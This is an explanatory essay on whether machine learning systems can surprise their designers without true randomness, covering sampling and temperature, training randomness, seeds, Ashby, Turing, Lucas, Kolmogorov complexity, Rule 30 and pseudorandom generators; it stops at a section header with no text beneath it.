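# Can a machine learning system surprise its designers without genuine randomness?

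## Where chance enters a machine learning system

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed and never finished. The engine, she wrote, can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Many people since have read the sentence as a limit on every computer. If a machine only carries out orders, then the people who gave the orders should be able to foresee the results, and anything they failed to foresee must have come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is chance: somewhere in the program, the designers put in the equivalent of a die. Does a machine learning system need that die in order to surprise the people who made it? (A surprise, in what follows, is an output or an ability that some stated observer, such as the designer, did not expect.)

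### Written rules and trained parameters

Lovelace was writing about a machine that follows orders a person has written one by one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared the digital computer to a clerk who must follow a book of rules. Programming means writing that book. Payroll software still fits this description well, because every line has an author who can usually explain its purpose.

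A machine learning system also contains a program of this sort, but the program is a small part of it. Most of what the system does depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a person. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

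In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain language model training through a guessing game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950. A player guesses a hidden text one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, the other player reveals the right letter and they move on to the next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model guesses tokens instead of letters, working through an enormous body of text. After wrong guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Three shorter stages follow. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses labelled to show which one a person or another model preferred, and then on problems, such as sums, whose answers a program can check.

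People write the algorithm that corrects the network's parameters, design the network's structure, choose the training text, and decide when to stop training. The algorithm produces the final values of the parameters.

### One token, step by step

A trained model's parameters stay fixed when someone types in a question. The software converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. This produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. This stage involves no random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the same text, parameters and numerical conditions produce the same scores every time.

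Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by the total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the formula doubles every score before taking exponentials, and the leading token pulls away.

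| Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Surprisal at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.6 bits |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 2.0 bits |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.5 bits |

Chance first enters when the software has to pick one token. The usual method is sampling. The software lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.67, the second covers 0.67 to 0.91, and the third covers the rest. The software then generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.80 yields the second token.

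The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and makes no random draw. People also call it temperature 0, a setting that software treats as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes greedy decoding's output as generic and often repetitive, which is the main reason developers prefer to sample.

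Sampling has the opposite fault, because it sometimes draws implausible tokens. Lowering the temperature makes such draws less likely but never impossible, and a long text gives them many chances to occur. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts 3 percent of its probability on implausible tokens at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A common remedy, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens before the draw.

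The software appends the token it picks to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, so one draw alters the scores for every later token. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-service agent, a model whose output can trigger actions, handling a refund dispute. It gives a probability of 0.64 to looking up the order and 0.20 to escalating the case, with the remainder split between asking a question and refusing. About one run in five would escalate, and its history would differ from then on from those of the other runs. Nobody could list all the possible histories in advance, because with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just twenty tokens.

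### Measuring surprise in bits

The last column of the table lists surprisals. The surprisal of an outcome is log 1/P, where P is the probability an observer assigned to it beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. At temperature 1, the three toy tokens have surprisals of 0.6, 2.0 and 3.5 bits, and the average, weighted by each token's probability, is 1.2 bits per draw. At temperature 0.5, the average falls to about 0.6 bits, but the rarest token's surprisal rises to 6 bits.

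Training also uses surprisal to measure error. Suppose the toy model is still in pretraining, and the text continues with the third token, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.09. The error is then 3.5 bits. Calculus shows that, to reduce it, the third token's score should rise in proportion to 0.91 (1 minus its probability), and the other two scores should fall in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, 0.67 and 0.24. The algorithm carries these corrections back through the layers and adjusts each parameter by a small step. This calculation, called gradient descent, involves no random choices. Repeated over trillions of tokens, it makes ordinary text less and less surprising to the model.

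### Where training uses chance

Chance enters through the inputs to that calculation. Before training starts, the software draws the parameters' initial values at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. If every unit in a layer began with identical weights, every unit would receive identical corrections, and the layer could never learn more than a single unit can. The software also shuffles the training examples and feeds them in small batches, updating the parameters after each batch.

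Some training runs use randomness only for the initial weights and the data order. Developers trained the language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) this way, using one number to control the weights and another to control the order. Other runs add more randomness. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists data augmentation, which randomly alters training examples (by shifting or flipping a picture, say), and dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them.

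Reinforcement learning depends on chance more directly. The model produces whole answers, a checker or a second model scores them, and the algorithm makes the well-scored answers more probable. An answer that the model never produces can't be rewarded, so the model has to explore, most simply by sampling tokens at a suitable temperature. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the probability of finding a correct solution by chance decays exponentially with the number of steps. If each step comes out right nine times in ten, a solution of twenty steps comes out right about one time in eight. A lucky draw in training also has a more lasting effect than one in conversation, because the algorithm adjusts the parameters in response, and those changes remain after sampling stops.

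### Seeds

Nearly all of the choices described so far as random are pseudorandom. They come from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed rule that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same stream, so a developer who records the seed can repeat a run and get the same choices.

Hydari and Iqbal supply code that illustrates how one seed can determine a whole sequence of sampled tokens. It uses two separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each copy samples 40 tokens at temperature 0.8, using its own random number generator with the seed 12345. The copies should write the same text. They start with the same prompt, so they compute the same probabilities. Their generators produce the same number, so they pick the same token. Their texts are then still identical, so the same reasoning applies to every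 later token.

The same holds for training, with one exception. Graphics processors, the chips that do most of this work, split long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. Rounding then makes the totals differ in their last digits, and no seed controls this. In the software library that *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* examined, developers could only turn the effect off, which caused a slowdown of about 15 percent. The rounding differences seem to matter much less than the choices that seeds control. For *The FID Lottery* (2026), researchers trained an image generator 24 times with the initial weights, data order and training noise fixed, so that only rounding differences remained. They compared the results with runs in which the seeds varied, and traced the variation in image quality to the seeded draws.

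### Three things people mean by "random"

Genuine randomness is variation from a physical source, such as radioactive decay, that the program's state does not determine. Even someone who knew every number in the computer's memory could not predict it. A developer can use such a source in a machine learning system, for instance to choose the seed, but the system does not ordinarily need one.

Pseudorandomness is the output of a fixed rule that looks random to an observer who has limited computing power and lacks the seed. By the strictest mathematical standard it is not random, because a truly random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, while a pseudorandom sequence of any length can be described briefly by giving its generator and seed. John von Neumann, who helped design early electronic computers, joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of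 sin". Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that his remark misses something essential. Cryptographers define a good generator as one whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from coin flips without the seed, and they conjecture that such generators exist.

The third sense is ignorance of an answer that the observer has everything needed to work out. For example, a digit of π that nobody has computed is already fixed, but most people would give each possible value a one-in-ten chance. Turing remarked that a machine whose choices followed the digits of π could pass for one with a die inside, so watching a machine does not normally show which kind it is. A language model's output under greedy decoding is likewise fixed by the parameters and the prompt, but the practical way to learn it is to run the model.

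All three look alike from outside because surprise depends on the observer. Suppose the toy model draws its second token, which has probability 0.24. An observer who knows the model's probabilities gets 2.0 bits of surprise. A developer who also has the seed and runs the calculation knows the token beforehand and gets none. Someone who thinks 50,000 tokens are equally likely gets 15.6 bits. For a designer who had ruled the token out, the surprise has no finite value, since log 1/P grows without limit as P goes to zero. Replacing the generator with decaying uranium would change the result only for the developer with the seed, whose surprise would rise from zero to 2.0 bits. A claim that a system is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the predictor knows and how much it can compute.

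People who agree on how chance enters these systems can still disagree about Lovelace's sentence. One view is that a program can produce something its designers did not put there only if it makes random choices. Turing thought that fixed rules were enough, since machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what their rules implied. Others argue that training gives a model abilities and habits that nobody chose, whether or not it involves randomness. Still others think surprise is irrelevant, because they read Lovelace as saying that to originate something is to produce an achievement of one's own, and a machine could surprise people without doing that.

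## The view that only chance can take a program beyond its designer

Suppose a mediocre chess player writes a chess program. Every rule in it comes from that player's ideas about the game, so its strategy should be no better than those ideas. A faster computer would look further ahead, but it would still judge positions by a mediocre player's standards. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who also designed self-regulating machines, proposed getting round this limit by using a Geiger counter as a source of randomness in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952).

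### Clicks and feedback

A Geiger counter clicks when it detects radiation, and the timing of the clicks doesn't depend on what the designer believes about chess. If the clicks settle some of the machine's choices, it will sometimes play a line that its designer would never have considered. Most of these lines will be bad, so the machine also needs feedback, which it gets by playing many games, keeping the choices that led to wins and dropping those that led to losses. After enough games, its play depends partly on clicks that the designer did not choose and on results that the designer did not know.

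The question extends well beyond chess. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, points out that a famous argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby thought he had a mechanism that violated this assumption.

Ashby gave the fullest account of it in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, a 1956 essay reprinted in the same chapter. He argued that producing new ideas is almost trivially easy. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary choices are enough to spell out the identity. A gas molecule makes a series of binary choices when it turns left or right at each collision. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the identity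 more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they spell out false equations just as readily, so nobody could learn trigonometry from them. A child who learns mathematics writes down fewer kinds of equation than a child who doodles, because the skill lies in leaving out the false ones.

This moves the difficulty from producing ideas to selecting them. A critic can then raise Lovelace's point again, arguing that the designer builds the selecting device, so it can select only what the designer made it select. Ashby replied that medieval engineers could have proved in the same way that no machine would ever multiply a man's strength, since no machine gives out more work than goes in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, because the small amount of energy the stoker supplies releases the much larger amount stored in the coal.

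Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagined a man who chooses which of two plumbers to call, a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can choose a simple test, such as winning, and leave the machine to find the rare strategies that pass it.

Ashby had already built a device that worked like this, the homeostat. It had four boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at their central positions, the machine kept changing its own settings until they did. There were about 300,000 possible combinations of settings, and Ashby had not foreseen which would work.

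However, the homeostat supports this view less than it seems to, because Ashby took the combinations from a table of random numbers. The table was complete before the machine started, so anyone with the table and the wiring diagram could in principle have worked out where the needles would settle. Ashby saw that a critic might trace the table back to the designer, and he suggested replacing it with a noisy vacuum tube. But with the fixed table, the machine had already found solutions he had not foreseen.

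### Two objections and a small test

Ashby also presented the chess argument at the Macy conference on cybernetics in 1952, where two engineers objected. Julian Bigelow said that noise contains no information, so feeding it to a machine cannot give the machine any new information. Jerome Wiesner said that a systematic search through the possibilities would do as well, on average, as a random one. If they were right, a list of the possibilities could have replaced the Geiger counter.

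A problem in Turing's 1950 paper is small enough to test both objections. Find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program could count up from 51, or it could pick numbers at random until one worked. Turing left out the answer, which is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. No other number in the range qualifies. (Only squares could, and 64, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196 all fail.)

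Counting up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st try. A program that draws at random and may repeat numbers has one chance in 149 of hitting 81 on each try, so it needs 149 tries on average and has only about a 19 percent chance of finishing within 31. But counting up was a lucky choice, since counting down from 199 takes 119 tries. The two directions average 75 tries, the same as a random search that never repeats a number. So Wiesner was right about this problem, and the simplest kind of random search does worse than he said.

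Turing recommended random search for a different sort of problem. He granted that it wastes effort on repeats, but thought this hardly matters when there are several solutions, and it saves the program from keeping a record of what it has tried. A systematic search may have to get through "an enormous block without any solutions" before it reaches one. Changing the puzzle so that any number from 190 to 199 counts as a solution shows how much difference this makes.

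| Order of search | Tries to find 81 | Tries to find any of 190–199 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up from 51 | 31 | 140 |
| Counting down from 199 | 119 | 1 |
| Random draws, repeats allowed | 149 on average | 15 on average |
| Random draws, no repeats | 75 on average | 14 on average |
| Steps of 37 from 51, going back to 51 after 199 | 30 | 5 |

Random drawing takes about 15 tries on average wherever the ten solutions are, while counting up could take anything from 1 to 140. That is an advantage for a designer who does not know where the solutions are and cannot risk the worst case. But the program that moves in steps of 37 also gets past the empty block, and it makes no random choices. Some arrangement of ten solutions would make it slow, though a designer would be unlucky to meet one. An order of search helps when it is unrelated to how the solutions are arranged, and a fixed rule can supply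 such an order.

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy a teacher. He thought random search was the better method because a great many behaviours would probably do so, and he called it "probably wise" to include a random element in a learning machine. He compared this to evolution, a similar search in which nothing could keep a record of the gene combinations already tried. He also thought an experimenter could work faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. This advice is about efficiency and doesn't imply that a machine needs randomness to surprise anyone.

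Bigelow's objection is about where the machine's information comes from. Identifying one number among 149 takes log₂ 149, or 7.2 bits of information. The random draw contributes none of them, because it is as likely to land on 82 as on 81. They all come from the test that checks each number, which provides them slowly. A "no" on the first try rules out one of 149 candidates and provides about 0.01 bits. If the test also reported whether each guess was too high or too low, eight guesses would always be enough.

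Ashby made much the same calculation in his 1956 essay. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, each with a hundred possibilities. A machine that can test only whole solutions has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to search and will never finish. If it can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Changing the source of the candidates could not make a difference that large.

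By the same reasoning, there is a limit to what a chess machine can learn from winning and losing. Turing noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A win or a loss therefore gives the machine at most 1 bit, and picking out one strategy from a million takes at least 20 games, whether the strategies come from a Geiger counter or a list.

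Ashby's later view was close to Bigelow's. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, he wrote that people and computers alike can select better than chance "only as a consequence of information received and processed". On this account, the clicks still supply variety, which is easy to produce. But the chess player gets beyond its designer mainly through the results of its games. The editor of Ashby's papers draws that conclusion about the chess argument and calls the environment the machine's co-designer.

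### Lucas and the allowable alternatives

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, doubted that a machine could go past the limits its designer had set, even with genuine randomness. His example was a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic. He allowed it a random device that settles its choices by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in the past half-minute.

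The designer can let such a device choose only among what Lucas calls "allowable alternatives". A machine may pick at random which theorem of Euclid to prove next, or which valid method to use. It may also add a random number to both sides of an equation, but if it adds a different number to each side, it will "prove" things that are false. Chance then affects which theorems the machine proves on a given day and in what order, but its finitely many rules and starting assumptions determine which theorems it could ever prove.

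Lucas used this result in a larger argument that human minds are not machines. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas held that a person can see that the statement is true, while the machine can never produce it, with or without radium. His point about chance does not depend on this step, which is open to dispute because the person has to know that the rules are consistent, and Lucas admitted that nobody can prove that absolutely.

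Lucas also considered a machine that might go beyond its original rules by provisionally adopting unproved statements and dropping any that lead to a contradiction. He argued that in choosing which statements to adopt, "it must proceed either at random or according to definite rules". If it chooses at random, nobody can outsmart it, but it will not imitate intelligence convincingly. If it follows rules, Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged set of rules as it did to the old one.

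Ashby's chess player does some of each, since the clicks propose moves and a rule selects among them. Lucas's limit to allowable alternatives holds here, because a machine whose clicks choose among legal moves will never make an illegal one. But every brilliant game consists of legal moves, so the limit excludes no game that a designer would want. The limit is even looser for a language model. Softmax gives every token some probability, so plain sampling could produce any text, and only a cut-off such as top-k rules any out. Even a designer who knows the limits of such a system perfectly may have very little idea of what it will write.

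Turing had compared machines to an atomic pile. In a pile below a certain size, the disturbance caused by a stray neutron soon dies away, but in a larger pile it keeps growing. Turing suggested that a large enough machine might similarly respond to an idea with a whole train of further ideas. Lucas conceded that this might happen, and that a sufficiently complex machine might stop being predictable, "even in principle", and do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. But he replied that it would then no longer count as a machine "within the meaning of the act".

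The mock-legal phrase refers to his definition of a machine, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts, and each part either does something fixed or picks at random from a fixed number of fixed operations. Under this definition, no discovery about computers could count against his thesis, because any computer that seemed to refute it would no longer count as a machine. But the definition does clarify what he was conceding. A language model is a machine by this standard, since its arithmetic is fixed and its draws come from a fixed vocabulary. Lucas thought that what a machine does when it follows complete rules "could, granted sufficient time, be calculated". The designers of a language model do not have sufficient time, and his concession does not cover surprises that arise only for that reason.

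### What the inequalities prove

Unlimited time is also an assumption of the view's most exact form, which comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Changing the programming language shifts every K by at most a fixed amount. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

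K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

K(x) is the complexity of the input, such as a seed. K(f) is the length of the shortest version of the program, and c is a constant that covers the few instructions needed to join the shortest programs for x and f. The inequality holds because the shortest program for x can pass its result to the shortest program for f. Together they print f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) cannot be longer than these two programs plus the instructions that join them.

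Suppose a designer writes a program of a million bits, gives it a 64-bit seed, and lets it print a billion bits. The complexity of the output is at most 1,000,064 bits plus the constant, no matter how long the program runs or how strange the output looks. Now suppose the billion bits come from a physical source as random as fair coin tosses. The probability that any program could shorten them by even 30 bits is less than one in a billion, so their complexity is almost certainly close to a billion bits.

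The best argument for the view that only chance can take a program beyond its designer is that, without data from outside, only a physical random source can make a program's output appreciably more complex than the program and its seed.

The inequality also makes von Neumann's joke about the "state of sin" precise. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), he explained that there is "no such thing as a random number", only methods of producing random numbers, and that strict arithmetic is not such a method. His example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). From 0.3 the sequence runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, which looks erratic. But if x is written as sin²(πα), each step doubles α and discards any whole number. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the sequence reads out the digits of the starting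 α one at a time and adds no information to them. On a machine that keeps ten decimal digits, they run out after about 33 steps, and from then on the sequence reflects only rounding errors.

Von Neumann still preferred to generate digits by arithmetic rather than with Geiger counters, because engineers check a calculation by repeating it, and fresh random digits would give a different result. He recommended simple recipes, such as squaring a number and keeping the middle digits, and thought people should judge them by their results. He also accepted that some strictly defined sequence might solve the problems that seem to call for random methods, which is close to what Wiesner told Ashby.

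The trouble with using K to defend Ashby is that it measures the length of a description, not the merit of what is described. A billion coin tosses have enormous complexity but contain no knowledge of chess. A program for perfect chess can be short, because it only has to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and then work backwards to choose the best move. No computer could finish the calculation, but K does not depend on running time. A perfect player would therefore have a lower K than a long table of random moves.

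A second theorem, the data-processing inequality, deals with information about something in particular. Let W be a fact about the world, X some data that bear on it, and Y anything that a program makes from X without looking at W again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces, on average, the surprisal of the other. Suppose that W is which of two chess openings is better, that each is equally likely beforehand, and that X is a test that gives the right answer nine times in ten. X then carries 0.53 bits about W. If a program uses a Geiger counter to reverse one answer in ten, the result is right only 82 percent of the time, and the information falls to 0.32 bits.

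The inequality holds for random processing as well as for fixed rules, which makes it a precise version of Bigelow's objection. The Geiger counter's clicks carry no information about which opening is better, and no processing can change that. Chance can therefore add unlimited complexity but no knowledge about chess. Anyone who uses the complexity theorem to defend the Geiger counter has to accept the inequality as well.

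Both inequalities are theorems, so they hold for every program. The whole output of a program never needs a much longer description than the program and its input, and processing data never adds information about the source of the data. But the theorems assume an observer with unlimited computation, so they don't limit how well a program can play or how much it can surprise a designer with an ordinary computer. Given the rules of chess, an observer with unlimited computation would already know the best move in every position, so neither the clicks nor the games could teach that observer anything about which moves are good.

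This is far from ordinary experience with programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained parameters take up megabytes and contain openings, tactics and long-range strategy. If AlphaZero's random choices came from a seed, the inequality for K implies that those parameters contain hardly any information beyond what is in the program and the seed. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and they blame the assumption of unlimited computation. They point out that, for anyone whose computation is limited, having a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

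## The view that fixed rules are enough to surprise

Program designers have limited computation, and Turing thought this was enough to answer the claim that machines cannot surprise us. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, either because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect or because he had calculated carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

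He blamed the opposite view on a mistake that he thought mathematicians and philosophers were especially likely to make, which is to assume that as soon as a fact comes to mind, all its consequences come with it. Anyone who knows what a prime number is has enough information to work out that 1,000,003 is prime, but few people could tell without dividing it by the 168 primes below 1,000. The same mistake makes calculation look worthless, because it would only tell people what they already knew.

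Turing expected a critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He answered that a person needs the same creative act to find another person or a book surprising. This does not settle who deserves the credit, but a designer can be wrong about what a program will do either way.

### The Manchester program

Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies, even in a thousand years, to predict the reply to an untried number. His remark about the digits of π suggests that such a program did not need a source of genuine randomness.

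The arithmetic supports his claim. At two seconds per reply, the observer could collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years. There are 10¹⁶ possible questions, so a table of those replies would cover about one question in 630,000. To predict the rest, the observer would have to work out the program itself.

An observer with unlimited computation could do that from only a few replies. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, as it is elsewhere in Turing's paper, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and the observer could try them all and discard every one that gave a wrong reply. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so if the wrong programs' replies are no better than guesses, about twenty replies would leave only the right program. Twenty replies are useless to anyone who cannot run that search. Turing did not prove that there is no more practical method, but it is easy to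 see how 1,000 digits of fixed instructions could baffle a person who sees only the replies.

Turing himself could read the program, so he and his challengers were different observers. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) defines predictability by what the observer can measure. Its predictor is an algorithm that receives some measurements and answers 0, 1 or "prediction withheld". An experiment is predictable for an observer if some such algorithm, using measurements the observer can make, gives any required number of correct predictions over enough repetitions and no wrong ones.

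Their main example is the doubling process behind von Neumann's erratic sequence, in which each step discards the first remaining binary digit of the starting number. After k steps, the first digit left is digit k + 1 of the original. An observer can predict it with certainty if their instruments measure the starting number that far, but not at all if they stop at digit k. Limited measurement precision also makes a double pendulum unpredictable after a while.

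As Turing pointed out, a digital computer jumps between distinct states, so a slight error in measuring a voltage does not turn into a large error later. Its designer can read every digit in memory exactly. The definition that Abbott and colleagues use sets no limit on how long the predictor may calculate, so by that definition the designer can predict any program that finishes without outside input. If such a program still surprises the designer, it is because the designer has not done enough calculation.

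### Rule 30 by hand

A rule can be simple enough to carry out on squared paper and still give results that its author would not guess. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 30 is

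new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. For the combinations from 111 down to 000, the results are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

The first row is a single 1 with endless 0s on both sides. The cell just left of the 1 becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The 1 itself becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell on its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. The new row is 111. At the next step, the middle cell becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0, and the whole row is 11001.

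| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 0 |
| 7 | 110111100111111 | 0 |

The left edge is orderly. From step 2 onwards, the rows begin alternately with 11001 and 11011, and applying the rule to those five cells shows that this alternation continues forever. The centre column has no obvious pattern. Its first sixteen values are 1101110011000101.

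Finding the centre cell after n steps by following the rule takes about n²/2 cell updates, since cells too far away cannot affect it in time. For a million steps, that is about 500 billion updates. Someone who knows the rule perfectly but has only pencil and paper can do no better than guess, and so gets 1 bit of surprise from the answer, while someone with a computer can calculate it given a little time and gets none. Nothing in the system is random, and it has no secret seed because it starts from a single 1.

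Sixteen digits without an obvious pattern are weak evidence, though, because there may be a pattern that is hard to see, as there is in the digits of π.

### Generators that pass every feasible test

The cryptographers' definition of a good generator is stricter. Let G be a rule that stretches a seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. A test is any program D that reads n bits and answers 1 or 0. The generator is good if, for every test that runs in polynomial time,

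| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | < negl(k)

Here s is a random seed, u is a string of n truly random bits, and negl(k) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k³. This is the usual standard for a feasible calculation. Trying every seed would distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits, but a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the definition is equivalent to requiring that no feasible program can predict the next bit from the earlier bits noticeably better than by guessing.

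Finzi and colleagues illustrate the strength of this standard with quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with the generator's digits than with truly random ones, timing it would be a test that the generator failed. So with a good generator, quicksort must run nearly as fast as it does with truly random digits.

The same reasoning applies to Ashby's chess player. If it learned to beat its designer more often with a Geiger counter than with a good pseudorandom generator, a series of matches would distinguish the two sources. No feasible computation can do that, so if the learning and the matches take a feasible amount of computation, the machine must beat its designer just as often with the generator, give or take a negligible difference.

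A defender of chance can still point out that the definition assumes a random seed, but the seed requires very little randomness. A machine that needed a billion clicks can instead use 256 coin tosses, made once before it starts.

### What generators depend on

No one has proved that any rule meets this standard. Generators that meet it exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that, given f(x) for a random x, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product seems to be slow on ordinary computers.

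Programmers already rely on functions of this kind. JAX, a software library for machine learning, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Rule 30 is another candidate. Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on rows eight steps apart. It learned to predict the later row from the earlier one with the lowest error theoretically possible, but its error stayed above the minimum when it predicted the earlier row from the later one.

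A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proposed x is easy to check by computing f(x), so if P equalled NP, finding x would also be easy and no function would be one-way. But a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that one-way functions exist. It would show only that some instances of some puzzles are hard, and a generator requires randomly chosen instances to be hard.

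Liu and Pass, in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, describe their earlier result that one-way functions exist exactly when a version of Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. This version measures the length of the shortest program that prints a string quickly. "Mildly hard" means that every feasible method fails on a small but not negligible share of strings. So whether fixed rules can imitate chance depends on whether an observer with limited computing power can recognise strings that have short, fast descriptions.

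In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the puzzle 3-SAT. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input.

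The refutation does not show that one-way functions fail. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time as far as anyone knows. The exponent in OpenAI's result is proportional to n·log log n / √(log n). If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the exponent for a puzzle with 4,096 variables would be about 4,240, compared with 4,096 for trying every combination. The new method would be faster only for much larger puzzles.

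According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the method also does nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Extra variables protect ciphers too. A formula that describes a cipher needs variables for the intermediate results as well as for the bits of the key, so a 256-bit key can lead to a formula with thousands of variables, and guessing the key directly is faster.

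Still, the hypothesis had stood since 1999, and its failure is a reason to be less sure of other conjectures that rest on nobody having found a fast method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms to break some of the cryptosystems now in use, though he also thinks a proof that P and NP differ is not far off. Breaking one cipher removes only one candidate generator. Even if every one-way function failed, weaker protections might survive, such as rules that are safe only against predictors whose running time grows no faster than k². Turing was also surprised when he guessed a voltage wrongly, and that surprise did not depend on any conjecture.

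### What undecidability does and does not imply

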